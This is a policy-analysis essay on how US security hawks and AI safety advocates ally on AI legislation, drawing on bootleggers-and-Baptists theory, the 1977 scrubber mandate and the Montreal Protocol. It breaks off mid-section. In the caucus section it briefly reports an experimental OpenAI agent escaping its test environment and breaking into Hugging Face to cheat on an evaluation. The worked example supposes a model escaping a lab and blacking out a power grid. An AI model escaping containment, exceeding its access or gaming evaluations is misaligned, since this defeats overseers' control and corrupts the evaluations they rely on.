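# Which AI safety measures survive when security hawks and safety advocates share a coalition

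## Security hawks, safety advocates, and what it means for a measure to survive

In United States politics, two groups with different worries often back the same laws on artificial intelligence. Security hawks judge AI policy first by whether it strengthens their country against rivals, above all China. Safety advocates judge it first by whether it lowers the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, whoever builds it. They worry about misuse, such as people using a model to attack power grids or build weapons, and about loss of control, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can correct it in time. A hawk who wants to keep the best AI chips out of Chinese hands and a safety advocate who wants fewer developers able to build dangerous systems can both support export controls, the legal limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad, without agreeing on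 why.

The alliance may serve security hawks better than safety advocates. If so, export controls and new government powers survive because hawks want them anyway, while compulsory tests of American models, and anything that slows American companies down, are dropped. This is plausible but hard to check, partly because the alliance has no membership list and a bill can pass Congress without changing anything.

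### What the hawks ask for

The hawks' main platform in Congress is the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The Clerk of the House's *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* lists 13 Republican and 11 Democratic seats, with John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, as chair. The committee can investigate and recommend, but other committees have to move the bills. In a November 2026 television interview, excerpted in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Joined Face the Nation to Discuss Nvidia and Jensen Huang* (2026), Moolenaar said the government should know where advanced chips go and American companies should get them first. He also wanted to end smuggling and "remote access", where a Chinese firm rents time on chips in someone else's data centre. He wanted Congress to write all this into law so that it would outlast the current administration.

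FDD Action is an advocacy organisation that lobbies for a tougher foreign policy, or, in the words of FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026), one that "does damage to America's adversaries". In June 2026 it organised a letter to the leaders of both parties, FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), with five requests:

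- congressional review of advanced chip exports, on the model of arms sales;
- a bar on Chinese use of American chips through the cloud;
- location checks on exported chips;
- pressure on allies to match American controls on chip-making machines;
- sanctions for "distillation", which means querying a model on a huge scale in order to copy its abilities.

The reasoning behind all five is that computing power is the foundation of AI strength, that America leads in computing power, and that China is finding ways around the restrictions.

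Heritage Action, the lobbying arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation, supports three of the same bills. Its House affairs director made the case in *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?* (West, 2026) by asking readers to imagine General Electric and Boeing selling Apollo 11 components to the Soviet Union. Heritage Action's campaign page, *Stop Giving China Our Chips!*, describes a new Cold War with AI as the main competition.

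Every item on these lists concerns what China can buy, rent or copy. A letter about export controls will naturally cover only export controls, so leaving out the testing of American models does not show that the signers oppose it.

### What the safety advocates ask for

Three organisations represent this camp in most of the legislative fights. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of a research nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a policy group led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Brendan Steinhauser runs the third, the Alliance for Secure AI.

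Their priorities beyond chips emerged in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Mollenkamp's CQ-Roll Call article, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the bill would have applied to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have had to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, submit to an outside audit twice a year, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, federal law would have preempted, or displaced, state laws on AI development for three years. Steinhauser praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed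 the preemption, which Carson called a "generational mistake". Both groups, then, cared enough about the states' freedom to legislate that they rejected a bill requiring outside audits.

This camp gained its own caucus in Congress on 19 November 2026, when George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists 29 members, including the three chairs. Eight of the 29 are Republicans. A caucus is a voluntary group and cannot pass legislation, but this one plans to endorse and draft safety bills and to have developers and officials brief members after serious incidents. In one such incident that July, an experimental OpenAI agent had escaped its test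 environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Whitesides introduced with Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, gives a sense of how far such members want to go. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the bill would provide for monitoring how capable frontier systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own. It is aimed at American laboratories and at systems the public may never see.

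### People in both camps

Some people belong to both camps. Moran, who chairs the caucus, also sits on the Select Committee, as do two of the caucus's founding members, Ritchie Torres of New York and Ro Khanna of California. Khanna became the committee's senior Democrat in January 2026, as the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026) announced. Carson, the president of ARI, is a former undersecretary of the Army. In autumn 2025 he and former national security officials signed a letter supporting the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip makers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to countries of concern. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* listed him among those officials under his old Pentagon titles.

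Safety advocates sometimes also use the language of security hawks. When the Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act, the bill on location checks, it cited 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs, but did not mention loss of control over AI. The fund may regard smuggling as a catastrophic risk in its own right, or it may have been writing for readers who care about China. The endorsement fits either explanation, so public statements are poor evidence of motive in this field.

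The labels therefore describe which test a person applies first, and the difference shows only when the two tests give different results. If an audit would delay an American laboratory by two months while a Chinese rival carries on, a hawk will oppose it by default and a safety advocate will support it, though either could be persuaded otherwise.

### The groups outside

Four other groups matter enough that lumping them in with either camp would spoil the analysis.

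Industry does not act as a bloc. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected to what it called the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft, but by September OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Another bill from Rep. George Whitesides and colleagues, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, drew endorsements from Google, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, according to Whitesides's office.

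The White House technology advisers share the security hawks' goal of beating China but disagree with them about how to do it. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* describes an administration that supports controls with a direct link to national security and opposes wider limits that would shut American chip makers out of foreign markets. This disagreement showed when, according to Lawfare, a Republican committee chairman promoted the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review chip exports, while the White House AI czar criticised it. The advisers are even further from the safety advocates on domestic rules. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, thought the number of Republicans in the new caucus notable because the White House had so consistently opposed regulating AI.

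Economic populists on the right focus on how AI affects American workers and industry. American Compass, founded by Oren Cass, appears most often among these groups. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* lists it as a supporter of the AI OVERWATCH Act, along with FDD Action and ARI. Child-safety groups focus on how chatbots and other products affect children. They have little reason to care about chip exports but a strong interest in state law. Safety advocates cite child safety when it helps their case, as Steinhauser did when he based his argument against preemption partly on what states had already done to protect children.

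### How a measure becomes binding

A member introduces a bill, and most bills go no further. If the responsible committee takes one up, it holds a session called a markup, where it amends the text and votes on whether to send the bill on. The bill then needs to pass on the floor of one chamber, pass the other in identical words, and get the president's signature.

Few AI bills can expect to pass Congress on their own, so their sponsors try to attach them to a bill that is likely to pass, most often the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill. Financial year 2025 was the 64th in a row for which Congress enacted one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, and that year's act ran to 794 pages of policy provisions and authorisations. A member who dislikes one provision on chips will rarely vote down the whole bill over it. Members can add provisions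 at several stages. Mac Thornberry (2021), a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, describes a committee markup of twelve to twenty hours that usually ends with a handful of votes against, after which any House member may file amendments for the floor. Negotiators from the two chambers later settle a single text, and they may drop a provision that only one chamber adopted. In 2025, the GAIN AI Act was in the Senate's version but not the House's.

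The same contest was under way again in late 2026. By mid-October the full House had passed its NDAA for 2027, while the Senate's had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* cites reports that three chip bills were in the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes that the bill's floor leaders assemble. Rocco welcomed the news for ARI in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. In his 12 November response to the resignation of Nvidia's founder Jensen Huang, Moolenaar called for export controls in the year-end defence bill (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA*). Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*,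 wanted the bill kept "clean", which in practice means without the chip provisions. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported an attempt to attach an exemption from competition law for AI.

The executive branch has quicker routes. The president can instruct agencies by executive order, as Trump did in June 2026 when he set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. An agency can also issue a rule under an existing law, as the Commerce Department did on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. Moolenaar welcomed that rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Two days later his committee published the interview in which he asked for statutes. Supporting the rule is consistent with wanting statutes, because a later president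 can withdraw an order and a later secretary can rewrite a rule.

Two offices in the Commerce Department carry out much of the government's work in this area. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* explains, issues the licences that exporters of restricted chips need. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests AI models and writes voluntary standards. CAISI has no power over models comparable to BIS's power to refuse a chip sale. In June 2026 it still had no founding statute, though the Obernolte–Trahan draft proposed one.

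### What counts as a coalition

A coalition exists around a measure when two or more groups support it, whatever their reasons. Groups can therefore be allies on chips without being allies on audits.

Some coalitions are agreed, meaning that their members settle on a common request and sign it together. The clearest case is FDD Action's June letter, which Eric Gastfriend of ARI and Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI signed alongside an analyst from the Heritage Foundation and several people from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The 22 signers gave their affiliations for identification only, so strictly speaking the agreement is between individuals. Other coalitions are parallel, meaning that their members support the same measure separately. Heritage Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund both support the Chip Security Act, each on its own website and for its own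 audience, and neither endorsement suggests that they coordinated.

Security hawks and safety advocates can trade provisions only if they negotiate with each other. One side might then give up an audit to gain a chip control. If they support a measure separately and it comes out weaker, the cause is probably industry lobbying or the president's objections rather than a bargain between them, although a sponsor may also trim a bill early to suit supporters who have not yet spoken.

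A letter can also combine separate requests that appeal to each camp. In September 2026 the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the House, urged Trump to seek coordination with China on safety testing and incident reporting, and to set clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. The first request will please safety advocates and the second will please hawks. This is weaker evidence of a coalition than joint support for a single measure, because either side could abandon the other's request.

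Coalitions also differ in whether they want to enact something, which requires winning at every step, or to block it, which requires winning only once. ARI and the Alliance were part of a blocking effort when they fought preemption, so success there would be little evidence that they could pass an audit law. A measure described as "dropped" may have failed because half of the coalition opposed it, or because that half did not care and spent its effort on something else. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart unless someone left a record of objecting.

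### What counts as survival

A measure survives if it becomes binding and somebody carries it out with its original safety purpose intact. Few measures meet that standard, and a plain yes or no would throw away most of the information, so it helps to say how far each one got:

1. **Introduced.** A member has filed the bill. This costs almost nothing.
2. **Out of committee.** The responsible committee has voted to send it on. The three chip bills had got this far in the House before they reached the defence bill.
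3. **Passed one chamber**, alone or inside a larger bill.
4. **Enacted.** The president has signed it or Congress has overridden a veto. An executive order or a final agency rule enters the ladder here.
5. **Funded.** Somebody has money and staff to carry it out. The NDAA gives no budget authority, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on its process points out, so a programme can become law in December and wait for a separate spending bill. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which is permission to spend and not yet a dollar.
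6. **Enforced.** Somebody has refused a licence, imposed a fine, delayed a release, or changed their conduct because they expected one of these.

Measures can also slide back down. The June draft contained its own slide: CAISI's new authorities would have ended three years after enactment.

The ladder tracks a measure's name, so whether its purpose survives needs a separate check. That purpose has to be defined before looking at the result, because otherwise whatever passes will seem to have been the goal all along. This is easy enough for audits but takes some care for chip controls, because their supporters' stated reasons are mostly about China. A safety advocate can support the same bill with a different purpose in mind. Frontier models need enormous numbers of chips, so whoever controls the chips can limit how many developers reach the frontier, and whoever knows where the chips are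 could one day check that a promise to hold back is being kept. Whether a chip control survived as a safety measure depends on whether it still serves that purpose.

Two hypothetical laws show how the tests work. Suppose Congress passes a Model Testing Act that requires CAISI to test every frontier model from China before Americans may use it, and exempts American models. CAISI gets its funding and rejects several models, so the measure survives in name to stage six, the top of the ladder. It also reduces misuse risk somewhat, since a Chinese model that helps amateurs with cyberattacks is dangerous wherever its developers live. But most of the original purpose is lost. Testing was meant to find dangerous abilities in the most capable models, whoever built them, and the strongest models are American. Because the law exempts those models, it misses the labs that matter most for loss of control.

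The invented law is close to a real proposal. The June draft would have had CAISI evaluate "U.S. and foreign AI systems", and removing "U.S. and" would produce something close to that law. Hawks already support one kind of foreign-only assessment. FDD Action's *Support AI Overwatch Act, Other Key National Security Bills at HFAC Markup* (2026) backed a bill requiring a detailed yearly report on China's AI power.

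In the second case, Congress bans the sale of advanced chips to China but lets the president waive the ban in the national interest, and the president waives it every time. The law keeps its stated purpose, but the measure stalls at stage five. BIS may have many people processing waivers, but every chip still ships. If buyers had to meet conditions to get a waiver, or if the president refused one sale in ten, the ban would be weak but would survive. Counting refusals can also understate a ban's effect. If exporters stop applying because they expect to be refused, the ban is working very well even with no refusals on record. It is more useful to compare actual sales with what companies would have sold without the law.

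### The measures to compare

Six families of measures cover nearly everything that the two camps have asked for.

| Family | An example | The safety purpose to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Location checks on exported chips | Fewer unsupervised developers at the frontier; a way to verify promises |
| State capability | Staff, money and a statute for CAISI | Officials who can see a danger for themselves |
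| Power to stop a model | An order to withdraw a model from use | Action before the harm spreads |
| Evaluations and audits | Outside audits twice a year | Finding dangerous abilities and careless practice early |
| Transparency | Published safety plans, incident reports | Outsiders who know enough to object |
| Slowdown | A waiting period before training a stronger model | Time for safety work to catch up |

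One bill can contain several measures. The 269-page Obernolte–Trahan draft included audits, published safety plans and authorised funding for CAISI. Negotiators could keep the funding, remove the audits and still pass a bill of the same name.

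## Bootleggers and Baptists: what the theory predicts about coalitions

Economists have a well-known theory about groups that want the same law for different reasons. Bruce Yandle published it in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. His example was Sunday closing laws, which shut bars and liquor stores. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because the laws closed their legal competitors on Sundays.

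In 1976 Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that the companies that had to obey costly rules sometimes feared he would get rid of the rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this by arguing that regulators try to limit their own difficulties rather than the public's costs. A simple rule that applies to everyone leaves fewer chances for mistakes, is easier to enforce, and causes less trouble with legislators who have an affected industry back home. Firms and unions want protection from competition and new technology, and a well-designed regulation can give them that while the public sees only the good cause.

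The coalition helps politicians because the Baptists give voters a moral reason to approve and the bootleggers help pay for reelection. Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. The Baptists also monitor enforcement once the law has passed, which protects the bootleggers' profits without the bootleggers having to pay for it.

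Smith and Yandle (2014), in their book *Bootleggers and Baptists*, argue that a regulation needs both groups to be adopted and to last. The two groups do not have to cooperate. The John Locke Foundation (2015) lists the book's four variants: bootleggers borrow the Baptists' language, the two groups pursue the same goal separately, bootleggers support the Baptists' organisations, or the government itself assembles the coalition. Heritage Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund fit the second variant, since they endorsed the Chip Security Act on separate websites.

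The part of the theory most useful for AI policy is about which kind of rule gets chosen. Bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They would back a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking, although a Baptist might well prefer the second. Yandle lists some signs that an interested party has shaped a rule: it prescribes a technology instead of a result, sets tougher standards for newcomers than for existing firms, or exempts whoever was there first. So a coalition can get its law passed, but in a poor form.

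### The scrubber mandate of 1977

The standard example comes from air pollution regulation. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit emissions from new power plants, and the agency set a ceiling of 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million BTU of coal. A plant could meet the ceiling by burning high-sulphur eastern coal and installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust gas, or by burning low-sulphur western coal with little or no scrubbing. Utilities from Illinois to Louisiana were increasingly choosing western coal, which alarmed eastern coal producers.

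Environmentalists had their own reasons to like scrubbers. They had spent years in court over old plants, where utilities proposed controls that would run only when pollution was worst and were hard to verify. A scrubber was a known machine that every plant could install. In the West, where low-sulfur coal was already cheap, requiring scrubbers would also cut emissions far below the legal limit and protect air that was still clean.

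Congress took up amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1976 and passed them in August 1977. It had to decide whether to lower the emissions ceiling and whether to require scrubbers at every new plant. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School reconstructed the debate, and the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*, a 1981 digest of their article, describes how each combination of these choices fared.

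| Ceiling | Scrubbing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Compulsory | Environmentalists' favourite and the most expensive; utilities and eastern coal both opposed it |
| High | Optional | Environmentalists and eastern coal both opposed it |
| Low | Optional | Cheaper and cleaner, by Ackerman and Hassler's account; eastern coal fought it and leading environmentalists sided with eastern coal |
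| High | Compulsory | Environmentalists and eastern coal carried it |

The United Mine Workers lobbied alongside the National Clean Air Coalition. A Sierra Club spokesman even regretted that eastern high-sulphur coal was having trouble finding buyers. Congress added language in favour of "locally available coal". The coalition never asked for a vote on an explicit requirement that every new plant install a scrubber. It accepted vague wording in the statute and put what it really wanted in the committee report, which fewer members would read.

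In *Clean coal/dirty air*, Ackerman and Hassler (1981) called the outcome a multibillion-dollar bail-out for producers of high-sulphur coal. They also thought it would make the air worse in some populous areas. The tough standard applied only to new plants, so utilities had a reason to keep old, dirty ones running (*Political Pollution*, Reason's review of the book).

Smith and Randle, both on the EPA's programme staff, disputed the damage in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981). They pointed out that Ackerman and Hassler had mostly attacked the EPA's 1978 proposal, which would have made plants remove 90% of their sulphur dioxide. The final 1979 rule let plants with low-sulphur coal remove less, so they could use a cheaper kind of scrubber. On the agency's figures, this change cut the capital cost up to 2000 by $34 billion, to $48 billion, and the final rule about equalled the low ceiling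 on both cost and emissions. Smith was defending his own work, since he had managed one of the studies he and Randle relied on, but a federal appeals court had also upheld the rule.

Their reply does not dispute the article's political history, which they even praised. The coalition did choose the instrument that kept eastern coal in business. How much harm that choice did is less certain, because the EPA corrected some of it when it wrote the rule.

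### The Montreal Protocol

Ten years later, a similar alliance produced one of the most successful environmental treaties. CFCs were chemicals that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974, two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, spent the next decade resisting regulation.

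By the mid-1980s DuPont's interests had changed. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, show that CFCs had become a poor business. American consumers had turned against aerosols, which left too much capacity, and prices did not rise in real terms for more than ten years. DuPont had already identified substitutes, but they would cost five to ten times as much. No customer would pay that while CFCs were on sale, so only governments could create a market for the substitutes. In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and pressure for regulation returned. In September 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits.

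DuPont's position differed from the environmentalists'. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set a 50% cut in production by 2000. Six months later a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The treaty has since halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

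Maxwell and Briscoe call this an alliance of "the green and the greedy", which would describe the scrubber coalition just as well. The two coalitions differ in how the interested party made its money. DuPont could replace every tonne of CFCs that the treaty removed with something more expensive, so its profit grew as the harm shrank. Eastern mines made their money by selling the sulphurous coal that caused the harm, so they needed a rule that cleaned up the emissions without reducing coal sales.

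DuPont also kept less than it had hoped. Congress taxed its windfall and restricted some of the substitutes, while electronics manufacturers found ways to do without its chemicals. The environmentalists had needed DuPont to get the treaty, but afterwards they were free to act against its interests, and they pushed for both the tax and the restrictions.

Withholding a chip from a Chinese laboratory serves both hawks and safety advocates, so in this respect chip controls seem more like the Montreal Protocol. If an American laboratory buys the chip instead, the hawks are delighted but the advocates gain much less, because the two groups' aims coincide on who gets the chips but differ on how many there are.

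### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the theory's predictions. Hawks and advocates each give a measure a value from −10 to 10, which represents the effort they will put into supporting it or, if the value is negative, fighting it. The weight of opposition is the effort that everyone else, mainly companies and the White House, puts into fighting it. A measure passes if the two values add up to more than the weight of opposition.

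In cyber testing, the government checks whether a model can help people attack computer networks. The loss-of-control audit is an outside check on whether a developer could notice and stop a model acting against the developer's intentions. The pause would halt the training of stronger models.

| Measure | Hawks | Advocates | Opposition | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | 7 | 4 | 8 | +3 | Passes |
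| Cyber testing | 5 | 5 | 6 | +4 | Passes |
| Loss-of-control audit | 1 | 8 | 11 | −2 | Stalls |
| Pause | −8 | 7 | 12 | −13 | Splits the pair |

Neither hawks nor advocates could pass chip controls or cyber testing alone, but together they can. The audit is the advocates' top priority, but it stalls because the hawks support it only mildly and industry is determined to stop it. The hawks oppose the pause, which leaves the advocates with 7 against the opponents' combined 20.

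Suppose a model escapes from an American laboratory and blacks out a regional power grid. Hawks now see the audit as a way to protect infrastructure, and the value they place on it rises from 1 to 4. Companies find it awkward to lobby against audits that month, so the opposition drops from 11 to 9. The audit passes by 3. The pause also comes closer to passing, with hawks at −6 and opposition at 10, but it still falls 9 short.

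The explanation that people accept for the blackout can matter as much as the blackout itself. If investigators find that Chinese hackers had used the model, the hawks will probably put their new energy into chip controls and cyber testing, and the audit will gain no support. The audit will also be 1 short again if, by the time of the vote, hawks have drifted back to 2 and the companies are willing to lobby again. Yandle's original article helps little with any of this because, as Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out, it leaves out the voters, whose anger makes lobbying awkward after a disaster.

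If one bill includes both chip controls, which could pass alone, and the audit, which could not, hawks value the bill at 8 and advocates value it at 12. Their total of 20 exceeds the opposition of 19 by 1, so the bill passes and the audit becomes law.

The audit may not stay in the bill. Hawks gain one point from it, but it cuts the margin on chip controls, which they want more, from 3 votes to 1. If a few votes look shaky, they will be tempted to drop it. Advocates could threaten to withhold support for chip controls without the audit, and on these numbers chip controls would then fail, 7 to 8. But the threat is weak, because advocates get 4 points from chip controls alone and nothing if the bill dies, and the hawks know it. The threat would be credible if advocates cared little about chip controls, or if they expected to bargain with the same people over next year's defence bill and wanted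 a reputation for carrying out their threats.

Someone also has to put the package together. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Political Entrepreneurs* describes political entrepreneurs as holding such coalitions together. In Congress, the entrepreneur would most likely be a member whom both camps trust, or one who controls the text of a must-pass bill.

Suppose negotiators take the scrubber route and replace the loss-of-control audit with an audit of whether foreign spies could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hawks value this at 6 and advocates at 4, while opponents put 7 against it, so it passes by 3 and everyone can say that Congress has enacted an AI audit. The new audit does some good, because nobody can supervise a stolen model. But it is worth only half as much to the advocates as the original, and it would not catch a model that misbehaved inside a perfectly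 secure building.

The arithmetic is crude because it treats effort from different groups as interchangeable, when one committee chair can have more influence than a hundred letters. Still, two of its predictions do not depend on the exact figures. A measure that hawks merely tolerate is vulnerable to anyone who opposes it, and if changing a measure's target would win hawks' support, the target will tend to change.

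### The charge that safety rules serve incumbents

People who apply the theory to AI usually cast safety advocates as the Baptists and the large AI developers as the bootleggers. Yandle did so in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems, and Microsoft and Google soon endorsed regulation too. Yandle conceded that Altman might be altruistic ("who can know?") but thought a sheltered market would benefit a company that had arrived first and could help set the standards. He also worried about arrangements in which competitors and officials meet continually, because each firm learns what the others are building.

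In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that the Baptists are naive, the bootleggers are cynical, and the bootleggers win. His precedent was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers presented as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail" but which he said made those banks larger. He also counted paid safety researchers as bootleggers. By that standard Andreessen is one too, since he invests in start-ups and stands to profit if his argument against regulation succeeds.

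The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, gives the most careful version of this argument. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and argues that the problem is competition. Leadership in AI has passed back and forth among five or six companies, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. That pressure gives established firms a motive to raise their rivals' costs, and they can shape the rules because they understand the technology better than legislators do. R Street establishes a motive and an opportunity but does not identify a safety law that a developer shaped to keep others out.

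The charge that safety rules protect incumbents is a fair objection to licensing but a poor one to audits that apply only to the largest companies. California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, both bills on catastrophic risk, covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on training runs, as the Institute for Law & AI (2025) points out, and very few start-ups have that much money. The 1977 rules burdened new plants and spared old ones. These bills did the reverse, so by Yandle's own list of signs they don't look like protection for incumbents. A licence of the kind Altman proposed looks more suspicious, because it would let officials keep newcomers out.

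The lobbying record does not fit the charge very well either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to protect them from competition. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy* describes an industry that wants no rules at all. That was less true by September 2026, when OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national requirements. Applying the theory would mean reading OpenAI's preferred definitions and thresholds before judging its aims.

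Companies can also capture a policy by weakening it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that industry influence could get in the way of safety as a regulatory goal, and *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies use protective technologies to steer governments towards voluntary standards. On this account, a firm profits from safety talk when the talk helps it avoid a law.

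### Other candidates for the bootlegger

Firms other than developers can also gain, and which ones are likely to do so depends on the measure. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would have gained from the GAIN AI Act's priority for American chip buyers, but would lose from a rule that made them investigate their customers. Defence contractors could expect business if the government builds secure data centres and its own testing tools, but they have no obvious stake in whether a laboratory publishes its safety plan. Chip makers lose sales to export controls, so some of the firms with the most money at stake have reason to oppose them.

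Audits of American developers have few natural bootleggers. Companies that sell audits would profit, and so would any developer that already meets the standard and wants its rivals to pay for the same work. A pause has even fewer. A laboratory in the lead might want a pause to preserve its position, but it would have to give up the revenue from its next model, and its investors would probably object.

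### A coalition of two Baptists

Judging by what they ask for, the security hawks are closer to Baptists, like the safety advocates, than to bootleggers. They gain from the alliance, but Yandle's bootleggers were in it for the money, and hawks have a principle of their own. Moolenaar wants chip controls because he thinks China is a threat to the United States, and those controls would cost Nvidia, one of the most valuable American companies, a good deal of business. Politicians and advocacy groups do get attention and donations from their causes, but so do safety advocates.

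If security hawks and safety advocates are both moral groups, the theory needs some adjustment, because neither brings a bootlegger's money and Yandle thought moral appeals could not succeed without it. Either the alliance will keep losing to industry until a company joins it, or the hawks bring something that can substitute for money. They may well do so, since they sit on the relevant committees, carry weight with Republicans who distrust regulation, and have a claim on the yearly defence bill that a safety group would struggle to make.

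Enforcement should also work differently when the partners are security hawks. A bootlegger is content as long as his competitors stay closed, and he leaves the monitoring to the Baptists. A hawk wants to keep chips out of China and will complain loudly when they get in. Hawks therefore monitor chip controls too, though they look for smuggling and not for how many developers reach the frontier.

The larger difference is that people who act on principle can be persuaded by argument. Better evidence about sulphur dioxide would not have led eastern coal producers to give up on scrubbers. But a hawk who comes to believe that an uncontrolled American model could do as much damage to the country as a Chinese one has a reason to want audits, even if he is offered nothing in return. In the worked example, moving the hawks from 1 to 4 on the loss-of-control audit is enough to pass it without an incident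 or a package, even against the full opposition of 11. Advocates can be persuaded too, and those who become convinced that China is about to take the lead may lose their enthusiasm for anything that slows American laboratories.

However, principles are harder to compromise on than profits. DuPont wanted decades and the EPA wanted ten years, but DuPont could accept a number in between because only its profits were at stake. A hawk who thinks a pause would hand the future to Beijing is unlikely to accept a partial one.

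Support for chip controls shows that hawks will accept losses for an American company, but only when its customers are Chinese. A stricter test is whether they will support a costly rule for an American laboratory whose model no foreigner has accessed.

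## What changes when AI risk is framed as a national-security problem

Safety advocates who want hawks to accept costly rules for American laboratories often describe the danger in the hawks' terms. This national-security framing presents an AI risk as a threat to the state from adversaries or attacks rather than as a product-safety or consumer problem. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, calls its power an open secret in Washington. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," she said in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

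If she is right, framing AI risk as a national-security problem is an easy way to win votes. But politicians who accept that frame tend to hand AI to security agencies, which have their own habits about what to look for and whom to tell.

### Speakers, threats and audiences

Scholars of international relations call the process of turning an issue into a security matter securitization. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the standard account. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares a threat to the existence of something valuable, often the state but sometimes an economy or a culture. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take measures that people would not tolerate in ordinary politics, such as secrecy, emergency powers or spending without the usual debate. If the audience rejects it, the speaker has only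 attempted securitization. The theory is about what people agree to treat as a threat, so it applies equally to real and imaginary dangers.

The three authors distrusted the process because they thought that calling something a security issue usually meant normal politics had failed. They generally preferred to return issues to ordinary argument and compromise. A safety advocate might reply that ordinary politics has produced very little federal law on frontier AI.

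Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, noticed that an issue can also become a security matter through routine work. Agencies write procedures, collect data and sign agreements, and the issue becomes theirs without anyone declaring an emergency. Much of what has happened to AI in Washington looks like this.

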